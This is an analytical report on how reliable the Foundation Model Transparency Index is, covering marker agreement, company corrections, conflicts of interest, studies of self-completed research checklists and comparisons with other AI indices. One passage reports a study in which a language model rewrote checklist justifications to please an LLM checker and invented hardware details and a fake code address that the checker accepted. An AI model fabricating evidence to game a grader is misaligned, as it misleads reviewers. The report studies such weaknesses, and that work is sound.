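When researchers write a report, the score also depends on how well they search. In 2025 Wan and colleagues tested this by having an AI agent search for the same information on the same six companies. They built the agent on Anthropic's Claude 4, one of the models being assessed. For each indicator, they gave the agent the question, the notes and the example answer. It could run up to ten searches of the company's own sites and read any PDF it found. Team members then compared its findings with their own.

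| Average per company | Indicators on which the agent found more | Indicators on which the people found more |
|---|---|---|
| Upstream | 0.5 | 2.8 |
| Model | 3.8 | 2.5 |
| Downstream | 8.7 | 2.7 |
| All 100 indicators | 13 | 8 |

The agent did better for five of the six companies and tied for Alibaba, with 16 indicators each way. Its results for Anthropic, which made the agent, were 13 against 9. That is close to the average, so there is no sign that it searched harder for Anthropic's disclosures.

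Wan and colleagues suggest that the domains differ because upstream facts tend to be in a few long technical documents, which people read more carefully. Downstream facts, they suggest, are scattered over help pages, policies and product announcements, which an agent can work through without getting tired or bored.

The human searchers had therefore overlooked something relevant on about one indicator in eight. Not every such find would have earned a point, but the researchers had no agent in 2023, so some of that year's scores were probably too low. Some of the rise in 2024 may have come from companies pointing to information that was already public in 2023.

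The researchers mostly erred by missing information. The agent also missed information, and it returned material that looked relevant but did not answer the question. Its answers were much longer than the researchers', which left more room for these false positives, and spotting them often took expert knowledge. Wan and colleagues don't report how many there were, so the share of the agent's findings that were sound is unknown. They combined the useful findings from both searches and left all the marking to people.

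The comparison has other weaknesses. The researchers were judging their own work against the agent's, and nobody can count the information that both missed. The agent was also built on a model from the first half of 2025, so the results are a poor guide to how well a current agent would do.

### How often two markers agree

Once the checklist is filled in, the score depends on how the markers read the answers. The simplest measure of their consistency is raw agreement, the share of decisions on which two markers independently gave the same mark. In 2025 the two markers each made 1,300 decisions and disagreed on 138, so raw agreement was 89.4%.

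Raw agreement flatters the markers, because two people who awarded points at random would still agree fairly often. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, corrects for this:

κ = (A − C) / (1 − C)

Here A is the raw agreement and C is the agreement to expect by chance. A kappa of 0 means that the markers did no better than chance, and 1 means that they always agreed. If both markers award the point on a share p of the indicators, then

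C = p² + (1 − p)²

The researchers have not published how often each marker awarded a point before discussion. The estimates below assume that both markers did so at the same rate, p, and that p equalled the average final score. For 2025, p is about 0.41, so the agreement expected by chance, C, is about 0.52 and κ is (0.894 − 0.52) / 0.48, or about 0.78.

| Edition | Decisions | Disagreements | Raw agreement | Expected by chance | Approximate kappa |
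|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1,000 | 148 | 85.2% | 53% | 0.68 |
| 2024 | 1,400 | 206 | 85.3% | 51% | 0.70 |
| 2025 | 1,300 | 138 | 89.4% | 52% | 0.78 |

These figures are respectable for a task that involves judgement, but they may be a little too high. IBM satisfied nearly everything and xAI very little, so a marker who guessed "yes" for IBM and "no" for xAI would often be right. Calculating chance agreement separately for each company lowers the 2025 figure to about 0.72.

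The two markers probably agreed more in 2025 because the indicators were more specific and companies answered them more directly. There may also have been less to disagree about, since both markers will usually give a zero when Amazon, for example, writes that it does not disclose something.

Even in 2025, the two markers initially disagreed on 10 or 11 indicators per company. Settling each disagreement by coin toss would typically have shifted a company's total by one or two points. The markers discussed the rules instead, so the real uncertainty may be smaller, but Google's two-point lead over Amazon is still weak evidence that Google is more transparent.

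Two markers can also agree and both be wrong. They belong to the same team, apply the same rules and read the same report, so both miss any fact the report omits. They can also be lenient in the same way, as in 2023 and 2024, when they usually rounded up if an answer seemed to deserve half a point. Bommasani and colleagues suggested in 2024 that later editions might use markers from outside the research team, which would be a stricter test of whether the written rules are clear. In 2025 team members still did all the marking.

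### Corrections and bargaining in the response phase

According to Bommasani and colleagues, companies had two weeks in 2023 to object to their draft marks, and all ten replied. The process has since become more interactive, with long email exchanges and video meetings over several weeks.

In 2025 companies clarified, corrected or added to their answers on an average of 18.9 indicators, and their scores rose by an average of 9.71 points. AI21 Labs gained the most, rising 19 points from a draft score of 47 to 66.

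Wan and colleagues do not say which companies the average gain of 9.71 points covers. It cannot be all 13, because no whole number of points divided by 13 gives that figure. Dividing 68 points by seven does, so the average most likely covers the seven companies that wrote their own reports. If so, those seven averaged about 44 before the response phase, and up to a third of their 29-point lead over the other six arose after the first round of marking.

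A gain of this size could come from several kinds of change. The marker may correct something they overlooked or misread. The company may disclose something new, such as a missing figure, after learning that its answer falls short. It may also reword what it has already said to match the notes.

Corrections make the score more accurate, and new disclosures make the company more transparent, even if they come late. The value of rewording is less clear. If Anthropic had replaced "including" with "namely", readers would have learned that its list of methods was complete. That is useful, but perhaps deserves less credit than publishing the size of the training data.

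Wan and colleagues attribute the vast majority of changes to what companies told them, and a small number to their efforts to apply the rules consistently. They do not break down the 9.71 points any further. The markers evidently did not grant every request, since companies amended about twice as many answers as they gained points. Readers could judge the changes for themselves if the researchers published the draft marks beside the final ones.

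The response phase also has a more basic fairness problem, because a company has reason to contest a zero but not a point it did not deserve, and its competitors do not see the draft. Errors against a company therefore tend to be corrected, while errors in its favour tend to remain unless the researchers notice them. This pushes scores upwards, especially for companies that put the most effort into their replies.

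That need not favour the largest companies. Wan and colleagues thank seven people at Google for their help and only two at AI21 Labs, which made the biggest gain. But a company that ignores its draft doesn't get this help, so its final score may be too low for reasons that have little to do with what it has published.

### The markers' ties to the companies

The markers have considerable discretion in reading answers and in deciding whether to accept objections, so their connections to the companies matter. The researchers declare these connections in each paper and say they interpret "conflict of interest" broadly.

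Kevin Klyman, one of the lead authors, started a job at Google in October 2025, two months before the results came out. Wan and colleagues state that they had finalised all the scores by the time he started, that he did no further work on the project, and that another lead author, Rishi Bommasani, reviewed his contributions. Their timeline is consistent with the scores being final by October but too coarse to confirm it, because it puts finalising scores, sending reports to companies and writing the paper in a single last stage from September to December.

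Shayne Longpre was an intern at Google in 2022 and 2024. In the 2024 paper he also declared that he had worked in 2023 on projects connected with BigCode, a research collaboration whose joint entry with Hugging Face and ServiceNow came first in 2024 with 85 points. Sayash Kapoor worked at Meta until December 2020. Percy Liang was a consultant to Microsoft, one of the companies scored in 2024, until May 2023. He also co-founded Together AI, which the index does not score. Nobody else who wrote the 2025 paper declared employment at the companies or any other affiliation with them.

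The Stanford centre that runs the index and its parent institute also have partnerships with Google and IBM. Wan and colleagues say these relationships did not affect the results.

The scores show no sign of favouritism. Google lost six points between 2024 and 2025, and Meta lost 29. IBM's 95 is the score readers are most likely to question, but IBM's answers are public, and anyone can mark them again using the published notes, as critics of the 2023 edition did for BLOOM-Z. The 2025 paper does not list who marked each company, so readers cannot tell whether the researchers kept people with past ties to a company from marking its report.

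## What independent checks of self-completed checklists find

In 2024, Writer disclosed how many chips it had used to train its model, for how long, and how much electricity this took. An independent assessor could confirm only that these figures answered the questions, not that they were correct, because the evidence for that is in Writer's own records.

Readers can at least check whether the figures are consistent. Running 1,024 chips for 74 days takes about 1.8 million chip-hours, so the 812 megawatt-hours that Writer reported works out to about 450 watts per chip, which is plausible for AI training chips. This check would have exposed a misplaced decimal point, but it might have missed a wrong number of days, particularly if Writer had calculated the electricity from the chips and days instead of reading it from a meter.

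An FMTI point therefore shows that a company's statement meets the standard for disclosure, but not that the statement is true. Anyone can check a few of the disclosures directly, for example by downloading DeepSeek's weights or reading Google's terms of use. For most facts about how a company built its model, the scorers have to rely on what the company says.

Scientific conferences offer better evidence of how often people give wrong answers on self-completed checklists. They have asked thousands of researchers to complete checklists about their own papers, and a checker can test the answers by reading the paper or running the code.

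An answer can mislead in several ways. Suppose Harrow AI, the hypothetical company, has to say whether it has released its model's training code. If it says yes but has released nothing, the answer is false. If it says yes because it has released the code for running the model, or plans to release the training code next month, it is interpreting the question loosely. If it has released the training code but doesn't mention that it trained the final model with a later version, the answer is true but omits something a reader needs to know.

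### Code that authors said they had supplied

In 2019, NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, required authors to complete a checklist when they submitted papers. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020) reports that authors said they had supplied their code for about 40% of the 6,743 submissions. The organisers also asked reviewers whether they had found any code, and at least one reviewer said yes for 71.5% of the submissions whose authors said they had supplied it.

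Not all of the remaining 28.5% were false. A reviewer can overlook a file, and NeurIPS expected code only with the final versions of accepted papers, so some authors may have answered "yes" because they intended to supply it later. Magnusson, Smith and Dodge (2023), in *Reproducibility in NLP*, found comments about such plans on a similar checklist for conferences in natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language. Some authors who planned to release code later had answered "yes", while others had answered "no" or "not applicable". Those who answered "yes" were interpreting the question generously rather than lying, but reviewers still had no code to look at.

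NLP authors said they had linked to their code in 45.9% of the submissions. Magnusson and colleagues estimated that the true figure might be about 33% if NLP authors over-reported this as much as the NeurIPS authors seemed to.

The reviewers' confirmation was also a weak test, because a paper passed if it included any code. Reviewers reported 5,298 times that a paper came with code, but only 2,255 times that they had looked at it.

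*Position* (2026), a paper on whether outsiders can verify machine-learning research, reports a closer check of the code that authors supply. The researchers collected the accepted papers from several large conferences, used a language model to find links to code, and tried to download the code. Across eight sets of papers, between 51% and 66% of the papers with a link had training code available. In the three sets where the researchers also counted test code, between 31% and 40% of the papers with a link had neither kind.

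A language model judged the contents, and the researchers think their figures slightly understate the problem. They also note that some repositories with thousands of stars contain no code, only an introduction to the paper. A link shows only that an author has set up a page, so someone has to open it to see what it contains. The FMTI's markers can check code this way, but not a company's energy bill.

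### Ticking every box

Magnusson and colleagues analysed 10,405 completed checklists from four NLP conferences held in 2020 and 2021. Authors had to complete the checklist to submit a paper, but they didn't have to include any of the listed information in the paper. Reviewers saw the answers, but the public did not. Overall, 62.7% of the answers were "yes".

The researchers did not compare the answers with the papers, so they could not measure accuracy directly. They found that, in general, the conference was more likely to accept papers with more "yes" answers, but papers with a "yes" for every item did not fit this pattern.

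| Conference | Submissions with "yes" to every item | Their acceptance rate compared with the average |
|---|---|---|
| EMNLP 2020 | 134 (4.5%) | 9.9 points lower |
| EMNLP 2021 | 238 (7.3%) | 6.7 points lower |
| NAACL 2021 | 79 (6.4%) | 3.3 points lower |
| ACL 2021 | 213 (7.3%) | 8.2 points lower |

Magnusson and colleagues suspect that some authors answered "yes" to every item just to get past a compulsory form. That probably isn't the whole explanation, because answering "yes" to everything includes saying that the paper describes how its authors collected new data, and the conferences' acceptance rate for papers with new data was about five percentage points lower than for other papers.

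NAACL 2021 was the only one of the four conferences that let authors leave items blank. Eighty-nine submissions had entirely blank forms, and their acceptance rate was 24 percentage points below average. Papers with a "yes" for every item came closer to the average acceptance rate there than at the other three conferences. Some authors who would have ticked everything elsewhere may have skipped the form instead, though one conference is weak evidence for this.

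The same study shows how self-reported answers can make a checklist look more effective than it is. An earlier team had examined 50 papers from a 2018 conference by hand, before the checklist existed. Researchers whose papers were accepted in 2020 and 2021 reported higher disclosure rates than that team found on eight of ten items, but they were describing their own papers. The rise could reflect better papers, overstatement or both, and Magnusson and colleagues acknowledge that their figures are probably too high.

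### Comparing answers with the papers

Liu and Shah (2023), in *ReviewerGPT?*, compared authors' checklist answers with their papers for a small sample of 15 NeurIPS 2022 submissions. Ten were chosen at random and five because they involved crowd workers or human subjects. Liu checked 119 items that the authors had answered "yes", searching each paper for keywords and reading it through. He agreed with the authors on 103 items (86.6%) and disagreed on 16.

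About one "yes" in eight had no adequate support in the paper. Liu deferred to the authors when he was unsure, which would hide some errors. But some authors may have revised their papers after completing the checklist, which would create mismatches even if the original answers were correct. With only 15 papers and one person checking, the true rate could easily be several percentage points higher or lower. Liu and Shah also looked only at "yes" answers, so they could not find information that authors had included but not claimed.

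GPT-4 answered the same 119 questions using the relevant parts of each paper. It disagreed with the authors on 12 of the 16 answers that Liu had rejected and on nine that Liu had accepted, so 12 of its 21 objections pointed to a real mismatch. That makes it useful for choosing which answers a person should reread, but not reliable enough to decide which answers are wrong. Half of GPT-4's errors occurred because the evidence wasn't in the text it had, for example because it was in a figure.

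A year later NeurIPS tried this on live submissions, inviting authors to run their papers through a GPT-4-based assistant before submitting them (Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues, 2024, *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers*). For each of the 15 checklist questions, the assistant compared the author's answer and justification with the paper and either found no significant concerns or recommended improvements. It processed 234 submissions, covering 184 different papers, and reviewers never saw the results.

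The assistant recommended improvements to between 8 and 13 of the 15 answers on every submission. The authors' comments give good reason not to count all of those answers as inadequate. Of 52 authors who described problems, 20 called the assistant inaccurate and 14 called it too strict. It treated one author's thought experiment as a real experiment and asked for details. It also couldn't read figures or follow links, so it sometimes reported information as missing when it was there.

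The changes that authors planned and made are better evidence. Of the 35 who described changes they would make, 14 planned to expand their justifications and only two said that they had answered a question incorrectly. Authors submitted 40 papers a second time. They changed at least one answer in 22 of them, usually just one, and reworded justifications in 39. More than half of the reworded justifications were at least twice as long as before. Authors mostly explained their answers more fully rather than correcting them, though those who volunteer for such a check are probably more careful than the rest.

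### Better answers about the same paper

Longer justifications help if they tell readers where to find something, but they can also impress a checker without informing anyone. Goldberg and colleagues tested this by having a second language model rewrite the authors' justifications to get a more favorable assessment from the assistant. The second model had access to the assistant's feedback and got three attempts, but it could not change the paper.

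Scores rose on 14 of the 15 questions, but some of the new justifications were made up. The assistant accepted one that described computer hardware mentioned nowhere in the paper and another that gave a fake web address for the code.

Anyone who clicked on the address would have caught the second invention. The first is harder to catch without a paper to compare it with, and an FMTI marker reading a company's report often has none. The test doesn't suggest that companies invent hardware, but it shows that a checker who reads only what the respondent has written can end up rewarding an answer for its writing rather than its accuracy.

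*Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) objects to self-reported checklists in general. It argues that the NeurIPS checklist "verifies intention, not execution", and that someone who had fabricated results could complete it as easily as anyone else. It also criticizes REFORMS, a list of 32 items that 19 researchers from several fields agreed on for science that uses machine learning. REFORMS asks for more detail than the NeurIPS checklist, but that doesn't help if the person completing it is making things up.

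That is right about fraud, but honest authors also leave things out, and a checklist can remind them to report those things. The authors who corrected their answers in 2024 had not been trying to deceive anybody.

### Running the code

A conference called STAI-X went further in 2026 and tried to reproduce the results in its papers (Dong, Zhang and Zheng, 2026, *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference*). For every table and figure, authors stated which script produced it, how long the script took, how closely a new run should match, and whether the submitted materials could reproduce all, part or none of the result. An AI agent then examined the code and, where possible, ran it. People reviewed the problems the agent reported before the authors saw them.

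The audit covered 133 tables and figures in 36 papers and led to 20 complaints about ten of the papers. Fourteen of the complaints were about missing code, and nine of those concerned a single paper, whose checklist falsely listed several scripts as available when they were not in the submitted materials. The authors acknowledged this, supplied the scripts and corrected the checklist. Their quick response suggests an oversight rather than a deception.

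All ten teams updated their code, and the reviewers eventually closed all 20 complaints. In six of those cases, however, the agent recommended closing the complaint once the missing code had arrived, before anyone had fully reproduced the result. The agent had also failed to produce any output for 85 of the 133 tables and figures, but it classified 68 of those failures as requiring nothing from the authors. It had only 30 minutes for each result, and some experiments took many hours. So not all of the 26 papers that drew no complaints had passed a full test.

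Dong and colleagues then repeated the audit on the ten papers with complaints, three times with the authors' completed checklists and three times with blank ones. The agent asked for a clarification or repair in 58% of its assessments with completed checklists and 72% with blank ones. Many of the extra requests were probably unnecessary, because authors had used the checklist to explain legitimate limits such as private data.

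But the checklist could also lead the agent away from a problem. According to one paper's checklist, a table could be assembled from saved results. In all three runs with the checklist, the agent did that and looked no further. In one of the runs without it, the agent traced the numbers back to the code that had generated the data and found that this code used a different threshold from the one described in the paper. The checklist's instructions were accurate, but an auditor who followed them would have missed the discrepancy.

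Auditors also make mistakes. A reviewer at STAI-X withdrew one complaint about missing code after finding the calculation elsewhere in the authors' files. Dong and colleagues also mention a large effort to reproduce papers from ICML, another machine-learning conference. The organisers of that effort withdrew an accusation of error after realising they had compared running times in different units. Respondents need a chance to reply to an auditor's findings, just as companies can reply to their draft FMTI scores.

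*ReproBridge* (2026) tested more broadly whether published code yields the published numbers. It drew 50 papers at random from 241 prominent ICML papers that had code and experiments. It dropped six because code or other materials were unavailable, four because the experiments needed too much computing power, and four because they depended on closed models. It tried to reproduce 1,463 measurements from the remaining 36 papers, and 1,029 (70.3%) were numerically compatible with the published values.

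The other 434 measurements include some that came out differently and some that the researchers could not run or could not afford to run, so the result does not show that 30% of the published values were false. It is still sobering, because a leading conference had singled out these papers and researchers could obtain their code. Code lets researchers check a claim, but they may still be unable to finish the check or reproduce the result.

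### What companies promised the White House

For AI companies, the closest equivalent to these studies concerns promises rather than checklist answers. In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies each made the same eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting model weights from theft and reporting models' limitations. By doing so, each company in effect answered "yes" in advance to every item on a checklist.

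Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, looked for evidence that the companies had done what they promised. Two of the four authors, Klyman and Bommasani, also lead the FMTI, which uses a similar method. The team divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched for evidence in material the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two people separately scored each company on every indicator, making 480 decisions in all.

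The companies averaged 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, though Apple signed only in July 2024, a year after the first group. No company had published enough to satisfy every indicator.

A zero in this study means that the researchers didn't find sufficient public evidence that a company had kept its promise, not that the company broke it. Except for the commitment on public reporting, the companies had not promised to publish such evidence, and they have good reason to keep some of it private. For example, 11 of the 16 companies scored zero on protecting their model weights, but publishing details of how they protect the weights may help someone steal them.

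The average for that commitment is given as 17% in one part of the paper and 22.9% in another. Only the lower figure is possible, because eleven companies scored zero and the other five each met at most two of the three indicators. The total was therefore at most 10 of the 48 available points, or 21%.

The low scores on bug bounties, which reward outsiders for reporting flaws, are harder to excuse. Companies averaged 34% on that commitment, and eight scored zero. A bounty attracts no reports if nobody outside the company knows about it, so a lack of public evidence is fairly strong evidence that a company had no bounty, or at least none that worked as promised.

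Some high scores mean equally little. Companies averaged 92% on marking or tracing AI-generated images and sound, but half satisfied the indicators automatically because they made no models that produce either. All 16 companies also earned a point for joining an information-sharing forum, because they belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. The researchers gave only seven the next point, for a forum that actually shares information on risks, and gave only OpenAI and Anthropic the point for sharing information with the government.

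The promises were worded loosely enough to be read generously. For example, the researchers gave Meta the point for "protecting children" because it worked with two child-protection organisations, although they noted that encryption on Meta's platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. They had decided to credit any constructive step, even if the company did other things that worked against it. The two scorers initially agreed on only 75.6% of their decisions, compared with 85% to 89% in the FMTI, and Wang and colleagues blame much of the disagreement on vague commitments.

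The study therefore shows that companies often fail to publish evidence that they have kept their promises, but it cannot show how often they break them. The researchers used only material that the companies released themselves, and left out leaks, press reports and outside analysis. They recommend that future commitments specify what would count as evidence and require companies to report, perhaps after six months, on what they have done.

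### Reviewers who can see private evidence

To check whether a company has kept its promise or reported its training figures correctly, an outsider needs to see records the company doesn't publish. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) found in *Frontier AI Auditing* that such access is uncommon, and that most outside assessments of leading AI companies use public information and products anyone can try.

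Assessors who work this way can run their own tests on a model and compare the results with those the company published. But they seldom learn the exact conditions of the company's tests, or whether the company toned down or withheld bad results.

Some companies let outsiders see more. Brundage and colleagues report that they usually do so under individually negotiated contracts, whose terms the public rarely sees. They also report that the company can influence when the assessment takes place, what it covers and what the assessors publish. An outside review of a company's risk report is more useful if it states what the reviewers asked to see, what they received and who decided on the final text. Without those details, readers can't tell whether reviewers who reported no problems had enough access to find any.

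Several of the paper's many contributors work for organisations that assess AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, and would benefit from more demand for audits. Their description of the obstacles is still credible, since they are partly admitting the limits of their own work. They propose audit levels ranked by how much an auditor can see and how little the auditor has to take on trust.

### How far the findings apply to companies

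In the studies of research papers, the clearest common fault is an answer that claims more than the materials support. Liu found this in about 13% of the "yes" answers he examined, and reviewers in 2019 could not confirm 28.5% of the claims to have supplied code. Both figures combine false answers with generous readings of the question, which cannot be separated without knowing how each author understood it. Some answers are plainly false, as with the missing scripts at STAI-X, but these studies show little sign that deliberate lying is common. Haste, optimism about future releases and poor record-keeping would produce most of the same errors.

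Nobody has a good estimate of how much self-completed checklists leave out. A checker who starts from an author's answer is unlikely to notice what it omits. At STAI-X, the agent found the different threshold only in a run where it had a blank checklist and had to search the code itself. For AI companies, some of the best evidence of omissions comes from lawsuits and audits of dataset licences, neither of which starts from the company's own account.

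There are reasons to expect fewer careless answers from companies than from researchers. An FMTI report takes weeks, and several departments may have to approve it. The company publicly puts its name to its answers, whereas the NLP conferences never published the researchers' answers. Most FMTI questions also require a specific fact rather than a tick, and a company that doesn't want to answer can say so, as Amazon did for 33 indicators. The researchers who ticked every box had less at stake, and their compulsory form gave them no comparable way to decline a question.

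Other differences, however, suggest that company reports may be less reliable than researchers' checklists. A researcher usually ran the experiments the checklist covers, while a policy officer completing a company's report may depend on what other teams remember. Companies also face higher commercial and legal stakes, which give them more reason to word their answers carefully and leave out what might hurt them. Finally, a NeurIPS reviewer can check a doubtful answer against the paper, but an FMTI marker has no comparable document for checking a figure for energy use.

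The error rates from research papers therefore don't transfer to companies, but they can be used to test how much an FMTI ranking depends on trusting companies' answers. IBM scored 95 in 2025 and Writer came second with 72. If 13% of the points at both companies rested on unsupported answers, IBM would fall to about 82 and Writer to about 62, and the order would not change. If 28.5% of IBM's points failed and all of Writer's held up, IBM would fall to 68 and lose first place. The ranking is much more vulnerable to differences in how carefully companies answer than to errors that affect them all equally, and readers can't tell from the scores which companies were careful.

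## Whether scores agree with other indices and with open release

An outsider who cannot inspect a company's records can still compare its score with scores from other organisations. Two indices that measure the same property should rank companies in roughly the same order. But in December 2025, xAI, which develops the Grok models, tied for last place in the FMTI with 14 points out of 100, while *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) placed it among the leaders at about 80%.

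### Why xAI scores 14 in one index and 80% in another

The Atlas measures how completely public documents describe a model. Its checklist has eight sections and 36 items, each worth a fixed number of points that add up to 100. For each item, a program searches the web, and three language models separately judge whether the information is detailed, merely mentioned or absent, with the majority deciding the label. Mamirov and colleagues scored 50 models this way for less than $3.

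Part of the disagreement could come from the choice of model, since the 80% is an average across xAI's models and the FMTI scored only Grok 3. But the AI Transparency Atlas also has an online dashboard with section scores for individual models, including three that the FMTI scored. Multiplying each section's score by its weight and adding the results gives these totals:

| Model | Atlas total | FMTI score |
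|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 (Meta) | 77.5 | 31 |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | 75.5 | 14 |
| Gemini 2.5 (Google) | 68 | 41 |

By the same calculation, the newer Grok 4 scores 93.5, so later models raise xAI's average. But Grok 3 by itself is still more than 60 points above its FMTI score. The two indices also rank the three models differently, with Gemini 2.5 first in the FMTI and last in the Atlas.

The weights also explain little of the gap between Grok 3's results in the two indices. Two sections of the Atlas, on safety evaluation and critical risk, carry 45% of the total. Grok 3 earned 36 of those 45 points (80%) and 39.5 of the other 55 (72%), so leaving out both sections would lower its score by only about four points. In the FMTI, Grok 3 earned none of the ten points for risks and model mitigations, so giving those subjects more weight would lower xAI's score further.

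The difference in questions matters more. The Atlas awards 16 points for facts such as the developer's name, the model's version and release date, and its inputs and outputs. A company can hardly release a model without revealing most of these. The FMTI gives one point for all of a model's basic properties. xAI also earned only eight of the FMTI's 36 downstream points, many of which cover subjects missing from the Atlas, such as how often the company enforces its usage rules.

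The Atlas and the FMTI give conflicting marks even where their questions overlap. Grok 3 lost only 1.5 of the Atlas's 15 points for model details. Architecture is worth four of those points, so the language models must have given xAI credit for documenting it. The FMTI's markers gave Grok 3 nothing for architecture. On training data, Grok 3 earned nine of the Atlas's 15 points. The items are worth seven, six and two points, so it must have earned the seven for describing its training dataset, yet it received none of the FMTI's 20 points on data.

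Two other indices are closer to the FMTI in how they rate xAI. *Openness Index V1.0*, a draft specification from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, gives a model zero for pre-training data disclosure if its developer discloses nothing or refers to the data only in general terms. It lists Grok 4 as an example, whereas the Atlas dashboard gives Grok 4 all 15 points for data. An earlier ranking by ARI, an American advocacy group, scored seven models on 21 measures of transparency and put Grok-2 last with 19.4 out of 100 and Meta's Llama 3.2 first with 88.9.

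The most likely explanation for the Atlas's high marks is a low threshold. According to the dashboard, an item earns all its points if the information is present and none if it is absent, so a sentence saying that a model was trained on public web pages could earn as many points as a full list of sources. Mamirov and colleagues argue that their method makes scores harder to inflate this way because it distinguishes detailed information from a mere mention, but the dashboard's rule has no partial scores.

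The search may also add errors. It covers blog posts and other public material as well as model cards, so a query about Grok 3 could return a passage about Grok 4 or an outsider's guess. The FMTI team, by contrast, used only what each company had published. Having three language models vote gives little protection against these errors, because all three read the same search results. When the FMTI team tried an AI agent, people had to remove material that only looked relevant. Mamirov and colleagues report no comparison between their models' marks and those of human markers.

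For xAI, then, the FMTI score is more credible than the Atlas score. The Atlas is still useful for finding subjects that developers rarely document, since it is cheap enough for anyone to run on dozens of models. The 50 models lost a total of 148 points on the item on deceptive behaviour. The item is worth four points per model, so under all-or-nothing marking 37 of the models had no documentation on the subject. Because the Atlas marks leniently, its findings that documentation is missing are more credible than its findings that documentation exists.

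### Agreement with the AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) rates companies' conduct using 37 indicators in six domains. Members of its expert panel gave letter grades only in domains they knew well, and decided for themselves how much each indicator should count. The institute then converted the grades to numbers, from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+, and averaged them.

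Eight of its nine companies also appear in the FMTI. Spearman's rank correlation measures how similarly two indices order the same companies. It is 1 if the orders are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. When there are no ties, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6D / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of companies and D is the sum of the squared differences between their ranks.

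| Company | FMTI 2025 | Rank | Safety Index 2026 | Rank | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 46 | 1 | 2.66 | 1 | 0 |
| Google | 41 | 2 | 2.01 | 3 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 35 | 3 | 2.28 | 2 | 1 |
| DeepSeek | 32 | 4 | 0.47 | 7 | 9 |
| Meta | 31 | 5 | 1.32 | 4 | 1 |
| Alibaba | 26 | 6 | 0.87 | 5 | 1 |
| Mistral | 18 | 7 | 0.33 | 8 | 1 |
| xAI | 14 | 8 | 0.65 | 6 | 4 |

The squared differences in rank add up to 18, so Spearman's ρ is 1 − 108/504, or 0.79. Two random rankings of eight companies would agree this closely once or twice in a hundred tries.

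Nearly all of this agreement comes from the top of the table, so it supports the FMTI less than it first appears to. Both indices put Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in the first three places, but among the other five companies the correlation is only 0.2.

If the FMTI measures transparency in particular, it should agree best with the Safety Index's grades for information sharing, the domain closest to transparency. Its correlation with those grades is 0.75, while its correlation with the grades for current harms, a domain based largely on models' results in safety tests, is 0.91. With eight companies and many tied grades, this difference could easily be chance. But the comparison provides no evidence that the FMTI measures transparency in particular rather than whatever makes a company do well in general.

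This may be partly because the information-sharing domain is an imperfect match for the FMTI. Two of the domain's ten indicators cover whether a company publishes a model's standing instructions and intended behaviour, which the FMTI also covers. Others cover whether the company signed various voluntary commitments, how it engages with lawmakers, and whether it endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence.

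Two indices can agree even if neither measures what it is meant to. Large AI companies with policy staff and lawyers publish more documents of every kind, which can raise their scores in both indices. The Future of Life Institute concedes that its evidence makes it hard to distinguish poor transparency from poor safety practice, and that it has to assume companies' official reports are truthful. A company that said little about good safety work would score badly in both indices, and one that exaggerated its work could score well in both.

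Companies' cooperation with the assessors also affects their scores on both indices. The institute sent companies a survey to fill gaps in the public record, and answering it counted as one of the information-sharing indicators. Of the eight companies in the table, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Meta replied, and they hold the top four places in the Safety Index. Three of those four also wrote their own reports for the FMTI.

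Two indices can rank a developer differently and both be accurate. DeepSeek comes fourth in the FMTI and seventh in the Safety Index. It earned FMTI points by publishing research papers with details of how it built R1, but it has no published safety framework, and the Safety Index panel gave it an F for that domain. The dates also differ, since the FMTI scored models that were current in May 2025 and the Safety Index used evidence up to June 2026.

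### Ratings of safety frameworks

A safety framework is a document in which a company explains how it will identify and control catastrophic risks from its models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) rated 12 of them against 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each criterion gets one of seven marks from 0 to 100%, rather than a yes or no. A promise that the company "will" do something scores higher than a statement that it "may consider" doing it.

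Anthropic came first with 34% and OpenAI second with 33%, while the median was 18%. Six of the companies also appear in the FMTI:

| Company | FMTI 2025 | Framework rating |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 46 | 34% |
| Google | 41 | 20% |
| Amazon | 39 | 18% |
| OpenAI | 35 | 33% |
| Meta | 31 | 21% |
| xAI | 14 | 16% |

The rank correlation between the two indices is 0.54 across six companies. About one in seven random orderings would agree at least as well, so this is weak evidence that the indices are related. Both rank Anthropic first and xAI last, but they rank each of the other four companies differently.

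Stelling and colleagues found similar differences between their results and other safety ratings. They put Meta one point above Google DeepMind, while the AI Lab Watch project gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. They explain that they rated only the frameworks, in which Meta made more explicit commitments, whereas other raters also considered research and model cards. That explanation is plausible, and it means that ratings labelled "safety" can measure quite different things.

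A framework rating also depends on a company's own statements about what it will do. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this, citing xAI, which promised in its framework to share evaluation results but released Grok 4 without a model card. They also worked for SaferAI, which had helped the Emirati company G42 write its framework. G42 came third with 24%, and readers may want to check this result against the published reasoning.

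SaferAI's ratings and the Safety Index shouldn't count as independent evidence. The Future of Life Institute's own panel graded the index, but the institute took the indicators for its safety-framework domain from SaferAI and used evidence that SaferAI supplied. If SaferAI had misread a framework, the mistake could have affected both.

### What open weights do to an FMTI score

Companies that release model weights score higher on average in the FMTI, as one would expect if openness and transparency go together. The five developers with open-weight flagship models averaged 50 in 2025, compared with 34.9 for the eight with closed models. Wan and colleagues report that the open group also scored higher in each of the three domains.

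| Release of the flagship model | Scores | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | IBM 95, AI21 Labs 66, DeepSeek 32, Meta 31, Alibaba 26 | 50.0 | 32 |
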